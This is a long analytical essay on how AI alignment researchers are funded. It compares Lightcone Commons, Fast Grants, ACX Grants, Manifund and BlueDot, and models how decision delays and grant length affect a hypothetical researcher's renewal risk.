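A direct grant therefore costs the grantor little when they expect the round to agree. A $10,000 grant to Lena has an expected cost of $2,000 to the grantor's budget if there is an 80% chance that the round will assign her at least that much and a 20% chance that it will assign her nothing. This should make grantors more willing to help someone whose rent is due. But it also rewards them for guessing what the evaluators will like, so they may avoid unusual researchers who can't get funding elsewhere. Habryka encourages funders to partly refill the budgets of grantors whose choices narrowly missed being funded in the round, and to give more to those whose grants turned out well. The second suggestion would reward independent judgement, but only after someone had assessed the results.

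Bridge funding may have to be large. Lena's living costs and tax come to $34,000 for 182 days, or about $187 a day. If her first grant ended on 23 August 2026 and she applied to Lightcone Commons that day, she could expect a decision after 61 days and payment within another month, so she would need about $17,000 to cover the gap. If she applied a day later, she would fall into the next round, with a decision due around 23 January and payment up to a month after that. The gap would then be about 182 days, as long as her original grant, and she would need another $34,000.

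Direct grants were limited in the first round. Habryka wants most successful applicants in future rounds to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. That would solve much of Lena's problem, provided a direct grantor had enough money and had time to find her application.

### Waiting for the next round

One commenter on Habryka's announcement calculated that applicants would wait two to five months for a decision, and thought this was slow compared with other major funders. Habryka replied that only the first round needed an early deadline, and that later waits would average about two months. He also hoped to switch to monthly rounds, perhaps in early 2027, and cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

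These averages would leave evaluators little time. If applications arrive evenly and rounds close every three months, the average applicant waits a month and a half for the deadline, so an average of two months leaves about two weeks between the deadline and the decision. But Habryka's instructions to applicants set the deadline two months before each decision, which would make the average wait three and a half months. With monthly rounds, an average of three weeks would leave evaluators less than a week.

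By 14 November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its home page that the first round's grants were decided. The target was roughly 23 October, so the decisions came at most 22 days late, and someone who applied on the last day waited no more than 83 days. That is about twice Lena's response time at her small fund, but much shorter than the wait in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

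At the Long-Term Future Fund, a single busy evaluator could hold up an application for months. Lightcone Commons should avoid this cause of delay because its round ends on a fixed date, whether or not a particular evaluator has read the application. That is an improvement for Lena, but she risks a prompt rejection from people who never looked closely at her work.

Funders can still delay the end of a round. Whenever one changes its budget or choices, the others may respond, and all of them must approve the final result. If this goes on too long, Habryka can negotiate a compromise or remove a funder. Funders then have two months to send the money, although applicants are told to expect it within one month. Any funder who fails to pay is barred from future rounds.

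### Paying evaluators a share of the money

Funders on Lightcone Commons pay fees on top of each grant, 2% to the evaluators who recommended it and 3% to the platform. A $20 million round would bring the evaluators $400,000, or about $57,000 each if divided equally among the seven confirmed at the launch. Each is expected to work at least 60 to 80 hours in their first round. Those who work several times the minimum, as Mowshowitz often has, would earn much less per hour.

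The fee should make it easier to recruit good evaluators and to justify time away from their main jobs, which the Long-Term Future Fund struggled with. But it gives evaluators little reason to look for people like Lena. Her $40,000 grant would earn an evaluator $800, or $80 an hour for ten hours' work, while a $1 million grant to an organisation would earn $20,000, or $2,000 an hour for the same amount of work.

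Evaluators also have a reason to overrate their own recommendations. A funder is supposed to stop giving through an evaluator once the next recommendation looks worse than the alternatives, so an evaluator who admits that their 20th choice is mediocre may lose part of their fee.

Funders can counteract this by reading evaluators' explanations and moving money to those who find good small grants. Habryka thinks many of the most effective grants are small. But funders can see an evaluator's recommendations more easily than the promising applicants the evaluator never read about. Paying evaluators a flat fee for each small application they investigate, whatever they recommend, would address the problem more directly.

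### Who chooses the evaluators

The evaluators confirmed for the first round came largely from one social and professional network. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at MIRI. Habryka and Caleb Parikh had worked together at the Long-Term Future Fund, and Parikh was also leading two of the contributing funds. Most of the ten people Habryka hoped to recruit next were well known in the same community. Lightspeed Grants had chosen its evaluators partly for their connections to applicants and referees.

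These connections let evaluators check a claim with one phone call, which matters when they have so little time. They also mean that the seven evaluators' opinions may be less independent. If all seven have heard about an applicant from the same two people, the applicant has fewer than seven independent chances.

Habryka has an unusual amount of influence for someone running a neutral platform. He selects the evaluators, his staff rate the applications, and he is an evaluator himself. Funders keep full control of their money and can limit his influence by bringing in their own evaluators. This is a stronger safeguard than the Long-Term Future Fund had, but it works only if funders know suitable people outside the network. Mowshowitz expects most new funders to be experts in quite different subjects, so many will probably start with the evaluators Habryka has chosen.

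## Fast Grants, ACX Grants and Manifund: quick decisions by a few people

Applicants to the first round of Lightcone Commons waited up to 83 days for a decision. Fast Grants, which opened in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19, aimed to answer within two days. Its founders included the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. They wrote in the online magazine Future (2021) that when the pandemic began, they found leading virologists still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus.

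### How Fast Grants answered in 48 hours

The founders of Fast Grants designed a form that scientists could complete in less than 30 minutes. Only people who ran their own lab or research programme and were already working on COVID-19 could apply. The call, as posted by the University of Guelph, offered $10,000 to $500,000 for projects that could help within six months. These rules meant evaluators didn't have to find out whether an applicant could do research at all, which takes most of the effort in evaluating someone like Lena.

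Fast Grants received about 4,000 serious applications in the first week and more than 6,000 over the whole programme. Twenty evaluators, mostly early in their careers, read them. At least three evaluators read every application that won a grant, but strong support from one or two could be enough for a project to be funded. Like the S-process, this rule helps unusual proposals that might not get a high average score.

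The first Fast Grants went out within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks, partly because evaluators often had earlier results to examine. According to the founders, NIH typically takes 200 to 600 days. In 2020, Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants.

The founders estimated that each evaluator worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That makes 400 to 800 hours in total for 6,000 applications, or four to eight minutes per application, compared with about three and a half hours at the Long-Term Future Fund. At half an hour per form, applicants spent about 12 hours for every grant awarded, compared with 855 hours in von Hippel and von Hippel's survey at a 20% success rate.

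The founders admit they were trying to find promising projects quickly, not to be perfect or fair. They doubt that more evaluator time would have changed many decisions. They may be right, but they don't report testing this, for example by having other evaluators reread a sample of the rejected applications.

They were surprised that a large share of the grants went to people at the top 20 institutions. They had expected to find neglected work outside the most prestigious universities, and evaluators didn't formally score an applicant's institution. Many of these scientists had little or no other funding for the work, so the grants may well have been good ones. But evaluators with a few minutes per application might also favor a familiar name without meaning to.

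In *Not so fast with fast funding*, Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic. But they argue that making such funding the norm would seriously harm transparency and equity, and probably wouldn't make science more creative or efficient.

A fast funding decision also doesn't speed up the approvals a project needs afterwards. Fast Grants funded a number of drug trials, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other internal offices were slow to approve them.

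### What the recipients said about their other funding

The founders later surveyed the people who had received Fast Grants.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They spend more than a quarter of their time on grant applications | 57% |
| They would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely | 78% |
| Their research would become more ambitious | 81% |
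| They would work outside their usual field | 62% |
| They would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely | 44% |

The last four rows all concern the same hypothetical freedom. The founders concluded that the usual system keeps some of the best scientists from doing the research they think is best.

The survey is weak evidence about scientists in general. The founders surveyed only recipients, and published neither the number who answered nor the response rate. The recipients all ran labs, had switched to an urgent problem early, and had just won money from a programme that presented itself as an alternative to the usual system. They were probably keener than most scientists to change direction. They were also only predicting what they would do, and it is easier to say you would give up a productive line of work than to do it.

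Of the recipients, 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the money, and another 32% said it sped the work up by a few months, according to a passage Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). The founders were more cautious. They thought most recipients might have raised the money eventually, and guessed that some important work came about six months sooner because of the grants. Comparing recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out would have been a much better test of the grants' effect.

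Collison later helped launch the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation that gives scientists eight years of funding not tied to any project. According to Fortune (2023), the institute builds on lessons from Fast Grants. A funder who favours quick decisions can therefore also favour long grants.

### Officials who could decide quickly but rarely do

For decades, the US National Science Foundation has let its staff make small grants without outside peer review. Its RAPID grants are for urgent research and its EAGER grants for untested ideas. Both usually get money to researchers in less than a month, while typical federal science grants take nine to twelve months of review, according to the think tank IFP.

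*Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024) cites a 2013 evaluation by Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander of the programme that preceded the foundation's two newer small-grant programmes. The evaluation found that one in ten of the earlier programme's grants led to transformative results, but that staff used it less than they could have. In 2009 the foundation's director urged staff to spend up to 5% of their budgets on the newer programmes, but they spent less than 3% even in 2020, when they were responding to the pandemic.

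Lang gives no figure for ordinary grants to compare with the one-in-ten success rate. Staff may also have saved the quick grants for their best ideas, in which case the rate would fall if they made more of them. Lang, who runs a small-grants programme himself, doesn't know why staff don't make more quick grants. Perhaps it is because an official who decides alone takes all the blame, which a panel would share.

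### ACX Grants: a blogger and his volunteers

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants and answers mainly to his donors and readers. The programme received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42, about 6%. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes 39 of these grants, which ranged from $5,000 to $150,000 and totalled about $1.6 million. Their subjects included asteroid detection and AI safety. Volunteer experts assessed the shortlisted applications in their own fields. Oliver Habryka was one of three who covered AI.

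Alexander told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas. Some missed out because the evaluators couldn't examine their proposals in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them, others because of complicated conflicts of interest or a lack of money. About 100 more people had offered to help evaluate, but he didn't call on them because no grant clearly matched their expertise. A fund like this can therefore have many volunteers but nobody who understands a particular proposal.

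The round also shows how one person with a budget can fund a strange idea. Some critics argue that AI systems trained on stories about dangerous AI may learn to behave like the AI in the stories. Alexander helped write a sceptical response, which ended by asking, as a joke, whether a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would then solve alignment. Aaron Silverbook offered to generate about 5,000 such novels with AI, and Alexander gave him $5,000, or about a dollar a novel. The idea probably would not have received an average score of 2.5 from the Long-Term Future Fund. It may well come to nothing, but $5,000 was a small amount to spend on testing it.

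Two of the $50,000 grants went to evaluators' own projects. One funded a company making germ-killing lamps, co-founded by Misha Gurevich, who is also Alexander's friend. The other funded a team of forecasters run by Nuño Sempere, who had reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees. Alexander disclosed both conflicts of interest and brought in an outside funder to share the cost. This was better than disclosure alone because someone else also had to be willing to fund the projects.

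Alexander has also reported what happened to some earlier grantees. A 2021 grant helped a reader, Nathan Ashby, begin policy work in Australia that grew into Good Ancestors Australia, an AI safety organisation that received $65,000 in 2025. Another earlier grant supported a safety study of the kind of lamp that Gurevich's company makes, with reassuring results. Elaine Perlman, who lobbies for tax credits for kidney donors, received a further $94,000 after 29 members of Congress had co-sponsored the bill she supports, although prediction markets put its chance of passing that year at only 25%.

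All three follow-ups concern work that Alexander was funding again, so they can't show how often his grants fail. He used a first grant as evidence for a second, which is easier when the same person makes both decisions. But Alexander expected the round after 2025 to begin in late 2026 or early 2027, so ACX Grants isn't an option for someone whose money runs out next month.

### Manifund: regrantors with their own budgets

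Manifund, founded by Austin Chen in 2023, accepts proposals all year. Applicants post proposals on its website, where anyone can read them, comment or donate. Some of the money comes from regrantors, people who use their own judgement to spend a budget given to them by donors. Like direct grantors on Lightcone Commons, regrantors can support someone without waiting for a funding round.

A grant can go through in days, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund has the equivalent of about two full-time staff, and it moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects between January and the start of November 2026.

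In 2025, 13 Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund (2026) appealed for money to repeat the programme and proposed a starting budget of about $100,000 for each regrantor. It looks for people with energy, good taste in projects, and contacts who lead them to promising applicants, and would like them to spend at least five hours a month on the role.

Thirteen people working five hours a month would put in 975 hours over the 15 months of the 2025 budget cycle. They made 146 grants in that time, which works out to nearly seven hours per grant, including time spent on proposals they turned down, compared with a few minutes at Fast Grants. Lena's evaluation took about ten hours of work spread over 42 days, and a regrantor can avoid most of that waiting while still doing most of the work.

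Regrantors can also fund people who haven't applied. In October 2023, Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for a desk and access to AI models. Long hadn't applied for a grant, but Becker paid him $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems and has raised more than $2 million.

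Manifund thinks many of the best regrants pay for things like travel, career changes and independent research, but its regrantors don't always spend their budgets that way. By mid-2026 they had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In the 2025 cycle, 18% of the money went to one research organisation, Forethought, which received $365,000 from five regrantors. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure. He acknowledged that he had wanted to spend his budget on individuals studying scheming instead, where an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. One large gift to an organisation he already knew presumably took less time than finding several such individuals.

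Public comments provide some protection against favouritism because readers can object to the reasons regrantors give. Two of the four regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure in that cycle mentioned possible conflicts of interest when explaining their donations. But comments don't help researchers whom nobody considered for a grant, and regrantors find many of their grantees through people they know. Manifund (2026) praises Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, for meeting early-career researchers through his mentoring and using his connections to find grants. This is a quick and sensible way to find talent, but someone who didn't get a place with a mentor also loses a chance of funding.

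Manifund's evidence that regranting works consists mainly of successes it selected itself. Its best example is Timaeus, an alignment research group that received $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged into Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the cost of all its regranting. This shows that the regrantors found a group early that a large funder later wanted to support, but not how much the group's research achieved. The earlier grants may also be part of what impressed other funders.

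### Joseph Bloom's six months

Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for about six months and had already received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund when he sought funding on Manifund. In July 2023, Chen and another regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave him $25,000 for six more months of work. He proposed to study small networks trained on recorded behaviour in simple grid-shaped worlds. He hoped that understanding how these networks represent goals would help people detect misaligned AI.

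Bloom published a first result in October with Jay Bailey, after several attempts that didn't work. They found some of a network's internal representations of its grid world and could manipulate them. Bloom then worked with Matthew Watkins on how a language model represents the letters in words. When they deleted a word's first letter from the model's representation, the model tended to name a later letter from the same word. They could change the representation but not reliably predict what the model would do next.

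In his progress report on Manifund, Bloom acknowledged that the work had gone more slowly than he expected, that neither post had attracted much attention on LessWrong, and that he couldn't claim to have advanced alignment much. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be, and some researchers suggested that his slow progress was a reason to change direction.

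He wanted to switch to sparse autoencoders, a new technique that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can often understand, such as "words that start with M". He asked his two main funders, including Abramovitch, and they agreed. By the time he wrote his report, he had spent two months on the new topic, built his own software for it, and joined the mentoring programme MATS under Nanda. A Lightspeed grant would pay for another six months.

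The software became SAE Lens, which interpretability researchers now use widely. Bloom also worked with Google DeepMind on a related project and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund has since said it would like him as a regrantor.

A funder who judged the original project by its results would probably have been disappointed. Bloom's funders had backed a person, and could approve a new plan without calling a meeting. But the Long-Term Future Fund had supported him first, and Lightspeed Grants did so later, so he isn't an example of someone whom only a quick, independent decision-maker would fund. Manifund's $25,000 may have kept him going at the right moment, but he had so many other supporters that nobody can say how much of his success depended on it.

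### Coefficient Giving hands its grants to BlueDot

Coefficient Giving has far more staff than Manifund, with 217 people, 119 of whom work on grants. Even so, its career development and transition funding aimed only to decide within six weeks. Applicants sent academic transcripts and short proposals, and evaluators could ask for an interview or consult outside advisers. Coefficient Giving also checked whether its money would make a difference, and could turn down a promising applicant who had equivalent support from elsewhere. These checks can prevent waste, but each one can also delay an application.

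In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began evaluating these applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety and makes quick grants of its own. At first, Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions. On 4 September it handed the whole programme over to BlueDot, with a grant to support the work, and it now sends applicants there.

BlueDot is much faster, taking an average of 12 days to decide on its Career Transition Grants, which offer $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The application form takes about 45 minutes. BlueDot's Rapid Grants, for up to $20,000, have a 15-minute form and an average response time of five days. By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026.

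At BlueDot, Lena would get her answer in 12 days instead of 42. If payment still took 30 days, she would have the money on day 42 instead of day 72. When her grant was running out, she could wait until around day 140 instead of day 110 to apply for another, and would have an extra month of work to show.

BlueDot does some of its checking after the decision. Lena's original fund would want one short report at the end, while BlueDot expects a brief update every week and regular conversations about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Grantees who find a full-time job have to return what they haven't spent. The frequent contact makes a hasty decision less harmful, since BlueDot should learn within weeks if a grant is going badly. It also gives the grantee less freedom than Bloom had, and a theorist who spends two months stuck on one problem may struggle to fill eight weekly updates.

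The handover also made it harder to get funding for a degree. Coefficient Giving paid for Alexandra Souly's master's degree in machine learning and supported Cecil Abungu's PhD on law and AI. Souly now tests frontier models at the AI Security Institute. BlueDot generally doesn't fund master's degrees or PhDs, because it thinks they are rarely the most direct route into the field. It makes exceptions, but people like Souly and Abungu would now have to argue for one.

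### When a mistake is cheap

Larger grants justify more checking. If an evaluator's time costs $100 an hour, spending ten hours on a decision instead of one adds $900. BlueDot's grants outside the career transition programme average about $3,000. For a grant of that size, the extra hours are worth paying for only if they reduce the chance of wasting the money by at least 30 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from evaluators who agree as little as NIH's did. For Lena's $40,000, a reduction of 2.25 points is enough.

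If an evaluator's hour is worth as much as Coefficient Giving's estimate implies, the extra nine hours aren't justified even for Lena's grant. This may help explain why it was willing to give its small grants to someone else.

The calculation assumes that a bad grant merely wastes its money. Some projects can do harm, for example by publicising a dangerous capability, and those deserve a second opinion however little they cost. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. A regrantor who consistently overrates friends, or people from a few universities, makes the same mistake with the whole budget, not just with one $15,000 grant. A second reader of any single application might not notice this bias, because each grant may look reasonable by itself.

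A fund could check for that kind of bias without delaying its decisions. After deciding, it could give a random tenth of the applications, including rejections, to a reviewer who is outside the decision-maker's circle and doesn't know the outcomes. With 1,276 applications, reviewing a tenth at an hour each would take about 128 hours, or a little over three weeks of one person's time.

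## Alignment researchers on one-year grants: how renewal works and what it costs

Most individual grants in alignment last a year or less, so a researcher who wants to spend three years on a hard problem has to win funding several times. A quick funder like BlueDot can shorten the wait for a decision, but the researcher still doesn't know whether the grant will be renewed.

### What a grantee can count on

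In early 2021, EA Funds described its grants as typically one-off decisions. Grantees who wanted to continue usually had to apply again, with no guarantee of funding. EA Funds could consider longer commitments, and it offered to tell grantees how easy or hard it thought getting future funding would be. But it also mentioned turnover among its evaluators, so a returning applicant might have to convince someone new.

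Carey (2023), in *Should we fund people for more years at a time?*, wrote that individuals, even highly capable ones, were usually funded for about 12 months at a time, while the largest organisations received money from Open Philanthropy every two to four years. There were exceptions, such as the Long-Term Future Fund covering half of Vanessa Kosoy's pay for two years.

Alex Turner's renewals went about as well as renewals can. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him five grants totaling $341,500. Nearly two-thirds of that came in the last grant, after the fund had seen several years of his work. He was also a PhD student when he started, so he probably had something to fall back on if the fund declined to renew.

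The Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Lightspeed Grants funded Joseph Bloom in turn. Having several possible funders helps when one runs short of money. But each had to decide separately whether to fund him, and he had to keep looking for money while doing his research.

### One researcher who stayed and one who left

John Wentworth is the best-known advocate of living on grants. By 2021 he had received several from the Long-Term Future Fund, and he wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that decisions typically took about a month. He thought a postgraduate or adjunct professor who could do good technical alignment research would probably earn more as an independent researcher. He also guessed that most applicants got funded if they could clearly explain what the field's most important problems were and how they would solve them. The fund was still paying for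 his work in July 2023, nearly four years after his first grant.

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and gave up in March 2020. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and to a similar fund run by the EA Foundation, and both turned him down. He knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

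In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn wrote that his results weren't obviously good enough to compel Christiano to continue. He also hadn't built strong enough relationships with people who could have convinced the two funds of his potential. He didn't complain about how anyone had treated him, and said he was the only one who should have done anything differently.

He had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without funding. Nine months at that rate comes to $45,000. To make that last another four months while he looked for his next grant, he would have had to live on about $3,460 a month before tax.

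Christiano and the two funds may have been right about Möhn, or nine months may have been too short to tell. Wentworth wrote after repeated renewals and Möhn after failing to get a first one, so their accounts can't show which experience is more common. No funder seems to publish the share of its grantees who ask for a renewal and get one, though that would be among the most useful figures for anyone deciding whether to leave a job.

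Some grantees leave for other work even though no funder has rejected them. A former grantee who commented on Carey's post said that job security was a huge reason for moving to other work, and that other grantees often had the same complaint. Another commenter misjudged the funding situation and applied late. The funder rejected the application, and the commenter temporarily couldn't continue doing safety research. This person could tolerate quite large swings in income but needed about six months' warning.

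### Eight months or two

A researcher who wants no break in income has to apply for renewal well before the grant ends. Suppose a decision takes two months, payment takes one, and the researcher allows another month for delays. Applying four months before the end leaves eight months of a twelve-month grant to produce evidence for the renewal. A six-month grant leaves two months, a quarter as much time.

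Lena could wait until day 110 of her grant to apply for renewal only because she knew the decision and payment would take exactly 72 days. If she had to allow four months for them, she would need to apply around day 60, when her first experiments might still be running.

Four months isn't always enough either. In the earlier example based on the Long-Term Future Fund's average response time, a fifth of applicants waited 154 days for a decision. Adding 30 days for payment makes 184 days, two days longer than Lena's entire grant. If she had been one of those applicants, she would have had to apply for renewal before she started work.

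Faster decisions therefore help researchers on short grants most. Cutting a month from the wait gives a researcher on a twelve-month grant 12.5% more time to produce evidence, and a researcher on a six-month grant 50% more.

The other cost of short grants is that they give the researcher more chances to fail. Suppose each renewal has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others. Someone on grants of L months who already has the first one needs 36/L − 1 renewals to work for three years without a break, so the chance of managing it is

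0.8^(36/L − 1).

| Length of each grant | Months to produce evidence | Renewals needed | Chance of three unbroken years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 5 | 33% |
| 12 months | 8 | 2 | 64% |
| 18 months | 14 | 1 | 80% |
| 36 months | 32 | 0 | 100% |

Six-month grants would offer the same security as yearly ones only if each renewal had a 91% chance of approval instead of 80%. But the researcher would be applying for each one with a quarter as much evidence.

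The 80% is only an illustration, and real renewals aren't independent. A funder that liked someone's work last year will probably like it this year. Suppose instead that half of all grantees are certain to get every renewal and the other half have a 60% chance each time. The average chance at the first renewal is still 80%, but now 68% of grantees last three years on yearly grants and 54% on six-month grants. The gap is much smaller, and it affects only the less favoured half, of whom 36% last three years on yearly grants and 8% on six-month grants.

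Short grants save the funder money if the people in that half are doing research that isn't working. But if some of them have slow projects, or are people whom evaluators find hard to judge, the funder loses some of the research it set out to support.

### The pull towards early results

Suppose Lena can choose between two problems. One should give her a small result that she can write up within six weeks. The other would be five times as valuable, but it will take her seven months to find out whether her approach works. On a twelve-month grant, she can take on either and have something to report when she applies for renewal in month eight. On a six-month grant, she applies in month two, when she would have nothing to show from the harder problem and the evaluator couldn't easily distinguish her from someone who is stuck.

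It would be reasonable for her to choose the smaller problem, but that is an inference from the timetable, and nobody seems to have measured whether alignment researchers choose this way. Their own reports are more limited. A commenter on Carey's post described having to plan the work to have something to show about six months into a one-year grant. Möhn connected the end of his funding with his results. Adam Gleave told Joe Collman that concrete output would count for more at his next renewal, but we don't know whether Collman changed his plans.

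Bloom's funders, by contrast, let him change subject after a slow first project. Evaluators who know a researcher well can renew a grant that has produced no clear success, though this again favours well-connected people.

Another commenter on Carey's post argued more generally that if a project has to be in the top 10% both for impact and for how easily a funder can understand it, and the two are unrelated, only 1% of projects qualify. The commenter suggested paying motivated people a basic income for several years so that they could ignore the second requirement, but admitted that how impact and ease of understanding are related is an open question. The two may well be related, because in a field without a shared framework, a researcher who can't explain a project to an evaluator may have trouble explaining it to colleagues too.

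### Carey's case for longer grants and Chen's reply

Carey proposed grants of two to five years for people who still had to apply every year despite having gone years without a refusal. Longer grants would save applicants and evaluators time and make planning easier, but he thought the largest benefit would be security, which people value more as they get older or have children. He suspected that funders overlook this because most of their own staff have nearly permanent jobs. Security might also cost funders less than higher pay or a nicer office, since grantees would probably return money they didn't need.

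Longer grants could save evaluators substantial time. Three years of six-month grants require six evaluations, or 60 hours if each takes as long as Lena's, compared with 10 hours for one three-year grant. The real saving would be smaller, because an evaluator who already knows the researcher can work faster.

Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, replied that job security has downsides that are hard to see. He had noticed that the places with the most secure jobs, such as governments, universities with tenure and large technology companies, also seemed to get the least done per person. Another commenter asked for evidence and cited research that found job insecurity harms productivity and health. Chen's comparison is weak because government departments differ from start-ups in many ways besides job security. The research cited against him studied ordinary employees, so its findings may not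 apply to researchers on grants.

His point about newcomers is better. A funder that commits $300,000 to one senior person for three years can't use the money for someone more promising who appears in the second year. If a fund supports three researchers at a time and renews 80% of grants when they end, it has room for about three newcomers every five years with yearly grants, but only one with three-year grants that end in different years.

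Short grants also shut people out. The commenter who questioned Chen's evidence pointed to parents, people supporting relatives and people with large mortgages, who may never apply for a job that lasts a year. Funders can easily overlook these people because they never receive applications from them, whereas funders know when they have no money for a promising newcomer.

Chen also argued that many funders couldn't keep a three-year promise. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund raised money to spend over the following year, and donors complained if they held on to it for longer. Donors also change their minds, and Chen had moved some of his own giving from global health to projects focused on the long-term future. One commenter said that CEA's programme for community organisers had briefly offered two-year renewals, then dropped them because its own funding was uncertain. The same commenter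 recalled hearing from an early employee of a charity in India that about five years of funding had transformed what it could build. This second-hand story is about an organisation rather than an individual researcher, but it describes the kind of planning Carey had in mind.

A funder gains more from being able to reallocate its money if it can recognise a better use for it. Evaluators who agree as little as those in the NIH experiment would often replace a good researcher with one who was merely newer. They should do better at renewals than at first applications, because they have a year of work to look at. By the third or fourth renewal, though, they probably learn little new about the person. This suggests making first grants short and giving much longer ones to people like Turner, who have been through several evaluations. Chen's objection about newcomers would still apply, but only to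 part of the fund's money.

### Monthly grants, notice and loans

Chen proposed a monthly grant that continues unless the funder stops it. The funder and the researcher roughly agree on what the work should produce, and the researcher sends updates. This formally offers less protection than a one-year grant. One commenter compared it with ordinary employment in the US, where an employer can dismiss someone at two weeks' notice but normally expects them to stay. Many people prefer that to a one-year contract after which they have to reapply for their job.

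If each monthly update took an evaluator half an hour, a year of them would take six hours, less than one evaluation like Lena's. But the evaluator would have to be available every month, and the Long-Term Future Fund's part-timers often weren't. A commenter who liked the idea warned that it depended on good supervisors, who were already scarce. Monthly updates could also increase the pressure for early results unless the funder said clearly that a month without progress was no reason to stop funding.

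A notice period would address the researcher's main fear more directly, by giving her enough time to apply elsewhere while still letting the funder change its mind. If Lena's fund had to give three months' notice, it would need to keep $20,000 in reserve for her. For 25 researchers like her, the reserve would be $500,000, while three-year grants would commit $6 million. That reserve is still large for a fund that starts with $1 million, but a fund with a steady income could build it up gradually.

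Someone also suggested tapering the payments, so that a funder giving an organisation $1 million for one year would automatically give it $200,000 for the next. At the same rate, Lena would get $8,000 after her $40,000 grant ended. That would cover about six weeks of living costs, more than half of her 72-day gap. But the fund could make only five grants for every six it makes now, since $240,000 pays for six grants of $40,000 or five of $48,000. It could recover some of this money by making the extra payments only to people who had applied for a renewal and were waiting for an answer.

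Open Philanthropy gave exit grants to organisations it had decided to stop supporting, according to a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023) who worked at the research organisation FAR. Individuals arguably need exit grants more, because an organisation with several funders can usually survive losing one.

Bridge loans work well only after a funder has approved the grant. One grantee got a quick approval from Lightspeed Grants in 2023 but still hadn't received the money two months later. An organiser of the programme offered to advance money to people in this position, which carries little risk because approved grants nearly always go through. A loan before the decision is much riskier for the borrower. Lena would need about $13,500 to cover 72 days, and if her fund then turned her down, she would be out of work and in debt. Bridge funding that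 she didn't have to repay would put that risk on the funder, which can spread it over many grantees. The Lightspeed grantee suggested that a lender could charge funders a fee, which would also give slow funders a reason to speed up.

Telling applicants their odds is the easiest step for funders. The same Lightspeed organiser offered waiting applicants personal estimates of their chances, some above 95%. When EA Funds paused its payments in 2025, it expected that in many cases it could tell applicants how likely it was to recommend them, even if it couldn't reach a final decision in time. A researcher who learns six months into a one-year grant that the chance of renewal is 30% can start applying for jobs at once. Yet in 2023 a commenter on Carey's post knew of few Open Philanthropy grantees who understood what would get them more money, or when they would get an answer.

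An estimate like this combines what the evaluator thinks of the work with a guess about next year's budget. Giving the two separately would be more useful. An evaluator could tell Lena that her grant would very probably be renewed at the current funding bar, but probably not if the bar rose by half a point. She could then judge how much to worry about news from the funder's donors.

### The shortage of 2023

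A researcher could lose a renewal only because the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its bar since the first grant. For example, someone who scored 2.4 in October 2022, when the bar was 2.0, could have received six months of funding. By the following spring the bar was 2.5, so equally good work with the same score would have been below it. A score of 2.7 would have passed that spring but not in August, when the bar was 2.9.

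In July 2023, only two years after his cheerful account of independent research appeared, Wentworth reported that funding had gone from surplus to shortage within a month or two. For years he had mostly heard from funders that they had money left after supporting every person and project they found promising. Now he heard that Lightspeed Grants had far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't afford all the grants it wanted to make. His information was secondhand, but the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed in the comments that it could use more money.

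Several commenters thought the shortage had begun earlier, with the collapse of FTX. One of them explained that FTX's money, and the promise of more, had encouraged people to start projects and join the field, and that these people were still there when the money disappeared. FTX had promised some grants that it never paid, and some organisations were afraid to spend what they had received in case they had to give it back. Other funders covered part of the loss, then received a large number of applications in their next rounds.

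Money may have been tighter for individuals than for organisations because the funds that made small grants had less of it. A commenter concluded this after calculating that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging about $38,000.

Applying to several funders gave researchers less protection than it seemed to, because funders can depend on the same donor. Commenters estimated that between 40% and two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, which had raised its own bar after FTX collapsed. Suppose two funders would each renew Lena's grant with 80% probability. If they decide independently, the risk that neither renews it is 4%. Now suppose they share a main donor, and there is a 10% chance that the donor cuts back so far that neither can renew anyone. If each funder's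 overall probability is still 80%, the risk that Lena gets nothing rises to about 11%.

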